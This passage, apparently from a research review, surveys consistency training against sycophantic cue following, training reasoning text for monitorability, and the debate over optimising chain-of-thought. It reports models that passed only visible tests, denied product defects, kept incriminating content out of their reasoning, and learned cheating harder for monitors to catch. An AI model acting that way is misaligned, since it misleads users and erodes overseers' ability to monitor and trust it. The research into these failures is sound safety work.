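Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation vector at text position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. Both prompts share the text after the cue, and the average covers only that text. Viviano and colleagues' ActDiff did much the same with X-rays and their shuffled copies.

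Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested what a perfect match would achieve. They copied the activations from the prompt without a cue into the run with the cue. When they did this at every layer, the small language model Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without copying. Copying at one intermediate layer raised the rate only to 65 percent, so the cue evidently affects the answer by more than one path.

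Both training methods made several Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash better at resisting wrong suggestions, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. But these tests included only wrong suggestions.

### Correct cues, moved cues and new cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, gave four methods a harder test. Besides BCT and ACT, they used AttCT, which matches attention patterns, and RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions, always placing a suggested answer before the question.

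All four methods reduced the influence of that kind of cue. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the cases in which a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of them. The methods had less effect on five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading worked examples, and BCT hardly changed how often Llama followed them.

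Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. On questions the models got wrong by themselves, both kinds of cue had succeeded more than half the time before training. After training, the drop for correct cues differed from the drop for wrong ones by −2 to +7 percentage points. Training gave the models little incentive to distinguish correct cues from wrong ones. About 80 percent of the training cues named a wrong option, and even when the cue was right, BCT's target was often the model's own wrong answer (for Gemma, on 144 of 239 such questions). When Gupta and colleagues made the target depend on whether the cue was correct, they mostly weakened the whole effect.

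Whether this counts against the methods depends on how much evidence a suggestion provides. Gupta and colleagues define a cue as text that offers no valid evidence, so successfully removing such a shortcut should produce equal losses for right and wrong cues. A model that doesn't know the answer also has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. In real conversations, though, people who suggest an answer often know something. In a 2026 study cited by Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who were right.

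The training failed more clearly when the cue moved, with most of the improvement disappearing when the same suggestion came after the answer options instead of before them. ACT reduced the cue's influence on Llama by 82 percent when it came before the options and by 17 percent when it came after, even in a comparison limited to cues that had originally been about equally persuasive. With the cue at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence on either model, and BCT made Llama more suggestible than before. A suggestion's position doesn't affect its relevance, but the models had learned to discount it only where it appeared in training, much as a network can learn to ignore small changes to a coloured patch and still respond to large ones. Llama trained with RMCT depended least on position.

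Gemma's good results with RMCT came partly from a bias towards the letter D. After training, it answered D on 54 percent of questions that contained no cue. A model that strongly favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues recounted, treating every wrong answer as a success for the cue and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the favoured letter. By this count, RMCT removed only 18 percent of the influence of cues placed just after the options, and BCT removed 36 percent. This is a familiar kind of relocation, in which a habit of favouring one letter replaces a habit of following suggestions.

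### The same pathway after training

Gupta and colleagues also looked at how the remaining errors arose. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) had traced the effects of several kinds of cue to one mechanism that is already present after pretraining, before developers turn the model into an assistant. The mechanism consists of a few attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Some attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and others carry much of its effect to the answer. Across the models studied in that paper, misleading cues overturned 4 to 98 percent of correct answers.

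Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of these heads in the trained models with their values when the prompt contains no cue. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining cue-induced errors, about as much as in the original models. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. They also copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either block before the circuit reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8 percent.

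So these two methods mostly weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit, but the circuit can still work. This is consistent with the old behaviour returning when the cue moves. The patching test covers only errors, so it doesn't show that the models still follow cues in cases they now answer correctly.

Both models are small and gave a letter directly without a chain of thought, so the results provide little evidence about how consistency training affects written reasoning. A model's behavior before training may also matter. Africa and Mani, in another 2026 study that Gupta and colleagues cite, applied such methods to models that were already sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). The models became more sycophantic, and the increase was significant with ACT.

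### Longer reasoning with no loss on the text

Training can also favour a better solution by changing how the model computes its answers. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, study models that are rewarded only for the final answer but may reason for longer during training. Performance on unfamiliar data can keep rising after performance on familiar data has stopped improving.

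A small case of their theory shows why. Suppose the task is to add one on a clock with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so that 2 leads back to 0. The training examples show only that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 2. A learner that may use any function can then give any answer for 2. If it must instead reach each answer by applying the same step four times, there are 27 possible steps on three numbers, and only one, adding one, fits both examples when applied four times. The learner must therefore get 2 right as well, although its training included neither that case nor the intermediate steps.

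Xue and colleagues prove a more general version for larger clocks, where most sufficiently large numbers of repetitions force the correct solution. They also describe a second mechanism, in which the shortcut remains available but regularization reduces reliance on it as the number of repetitions grows. In their experiments, accuracy on new mathematical topics kept rising as the model was allowed to reason for longer, even after accuracy on the training topics had levelled off. Longer reasoning could also have helped for other reasons, because a shift between topics doesn't isolate a known shortcut. A model can also use a long chain of thought to defend the professor's answer.

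### Training the text to carry more information

A developer could reward text that helps a reader predict what the model will do, instead of penalizing bad reasoning. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as whether a monitor, which can be a person or another model, can predict some property of the model's behaviour from the text. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since the text can omit steps the reader can fill in. For example, a reader who knows that 2×2=4 can follow a long multiplication that skips that step.

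Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, optimize the mutual information between the reasoning text $Z$ and the output $O$, given the prompt $X$. This measures how much the text adds to what the prompt already reveals about the output. For each prompt they sample $n$ pairs of text $z_i$ and output $o_i$, and reward text $i$ by

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

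where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own text and 0.2 after each of three other texts. The average is 0.35, and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If the answer has probability 0.8 after all four texts, the reward is zero, because it makes no difference which one the model wrote.

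Two additions keep this from going wrong. The most informative quarter of the texts for a prompt all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. A constraint also limits how far the probability of an output, given the same prompt and the same text, can move from its original value:

$$\max_\theta\;R_{\text{MI}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(O\mid X,Z)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(O\mid X,Z)\big)\le\epsilon$$

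$R_{\text{MI}}$ is the resulting reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the difference between the two distributions. The constraint penalizes changes to what a given text leads to. The procedure uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor's verdict, so it doesn't steer the model towards any particular check.

Anwar and colleagues first applied it to two models whose reasoning had become uninformative. One answered customers' questions about defective products, and the other wrote programs that often passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows a control that rewards only longer reasoning.

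| Measure | Before | After | Longer text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect disclosed | 17.3 | 74.6 | – |
| Product defect denied | 55.6 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Refusal to answer | 27.1 | 0.8 | 67.1 |
| Remaining denials that the monitor caught | 39.5 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Programs that really worked | 11.2 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| Programs that passed only the visible tests | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Of these, caught by the monitor | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
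| False alarms on other programs | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The behaviour improved along with the text, which most explanation penalties on classifiers did not achieve. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its text now shows what it is doing, from replacement, in which the model moves to another combination of text and behaviour. Most of the gain in programming came from replacement. The trained model wrote different plans, which the old model would also have turned into correct code. Longer text alone didn't have this effect. But the improvement was partial, since the monitor still missed over 60 percent of the remaining bad programs, and the customer-service model disclosed a smaller share of defects than its original 98.8 percent.

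Training models to reason briefly also removes information from their reasoning, and the method recovered some of it. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56 percent of the average loss in monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss in monitorability.

Anwar and colleagues took models that nobody had degraded and tested whether a reader could predict from part of the reasoning if the final response to a harmful request would be safe. On the HarmBench benchmark, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, and a linear probe on the model's activations improved from 71.4 to 80.2 percent. Both served as held-out checks because neither was part of the loss. However, the measured influence of the reasoning text on the outcome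 didn't increase on these benchmarks. The researchers attribute the gain partly to fewer cases in which the reasoning pointed to one response and the model gave another.

### Disclosing facts is not the same as disclosing a cue

The rise from 17.3 to 74.6 percent concerns facts about a product. It doesn't show that the model also became better at stating what had influenced it. The objective can fail to reward such statements because it measures what the text adds to the prompt, and the professor's remark is already in the prompt. If the remark makes the model answer B whatever it writes, every text gives B the same probability and earns a reward of zero, including a text that cites the professor.

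Anwar and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this case, giving GPT-OSS-20B ethical dilemmas with two possible verdicts, A and B, and a cue that favoured B. After training, the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final verdict rose from 24 to 32 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The texts also became more than twice as long, so such passages were sparser. The model's reasoning may have come to matter more, but it chose B about as often as before, so the training didn't remove the cue's influence.

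According to Anwar and colleagues, a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy, possibly because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its text. This seemingly simpler way to get disclosure also requires someone to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

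Ferreira and colleagues' text classifier is the closest parallel to penalties on reasoning text, since its attention map improved greatly while its reliance on other words hardly changed. The gap between a model's explanation and what it relies on can be wider with written reasoning. A gradient penalty at least rules out some ways of using a shortcut, such as a linear dependence on the marked pixels, whereas a penalty on wording rules out only uses of a cue that depend on the written reasoning.

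Language models can also adjust their reasoning text on request to some extent, whereas a classifier can't follow instructions about its heat map. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

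Testing by intervention is easier with a language model than with a classifier. A researcher can delete a suggestion from a prompt, move it, or make it name another option without changing anything else, whereas painting over a patch on a skin photograph disturbs more than the patch. Rewarding length alone, or shifting the original model's preference among answer letters, serves as a control, as random masks did for HINT.

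Language models have no good counterpart to masks, however. Researchers know where the square is in Decoy MNIST, but nobody can list all the cues that might sway a language model. The weak transfer to new kinds of cue suggests that training on a few doesn't cover the rest. Text that merely reports what the model is doing may therefore be useful in a way that a heat map rarely is, because a reader can notice in it a cue that nobody thought to test.

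### Should explanations stay out of training?

That use depends on the text remaining informative, and many researchers conclude that developers shouldn't train on it at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues more generally in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that if training optimizes the signals people use to see what a model is doing, they soon lose the ability to see it, including where they need it most.

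Developers have adopted a version of this rule for the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on reasoning text and uses it to detect misbehaviour, including in models it deploys internally. OpenAI has also committed to reporting monitorability for future models as long as this remains an important part of its safety strategy. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* judged most leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

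Keeping to the rule has proved difficult. In 2026, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to a technical error that had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error, which Anthropic had already disclosed, also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that such mistakes make every later reading of the chain of thought less trustworthy, though it grants that Anthropic didn't rely much on the chain of thought for the claims in its risk report.

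OpenAI found a similar problem in some of its own training runs and concluded that the damage was probably small. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the added concern. But measurements of average monitorability could miss changes in rare behavior, such as a model mentioning a worrying goal. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the models had learned to leave out such things.

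The opposing argument is that leaving the reasoning text alone doesn't protect it. Rewards for outputs can also affect the reasoning, and new models partly learn from the outputs of old ones. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra even though preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. Anwar and colleagues therefore want developers to train for monitorability in a separate stage, in addition to existing protections. They also warn that good scores could create false confidence if the text fails under other monitors. They recommend tests beyond those used in development and safeguards that don't depend on the text.

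Both sides accept that a signal loses value as a check once training rewards the model for making it look good. They disagree about whether every kind of training on explanations does this. The case for an exception is strongest when the loss doesn't specify what the text should look like, as with mutual information, or doesn't reward the model for a good result on the check. Casademunt and colleagues did the latter by projecting unwanted concepts out of the activations during fine-tuning. Checks not used in training can then show whether anything besides the trained signal has changed, as held-out explainers did for classifiers. Anwar and colleagues' monitors and probes are checks of this kind, but their study doesn't establish whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

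A held-out check also stays independent only if developers don't keep using it to choose models. Redwood Research points out that discarding every model caught cheating on its tasks may favour models whose cheating is harder to detect, even if the detector isn't part of any loss function. The same applies to a probe or monitor used to choose between training methods. To keep a check independent, developers have to control how they use its results as well as what enters the loss.

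Developers can at least easily test whether the reward depends on the chain of thought. Redwood Research suggests altering only the chain of thought in random training episodes and checking whether the reward changes.
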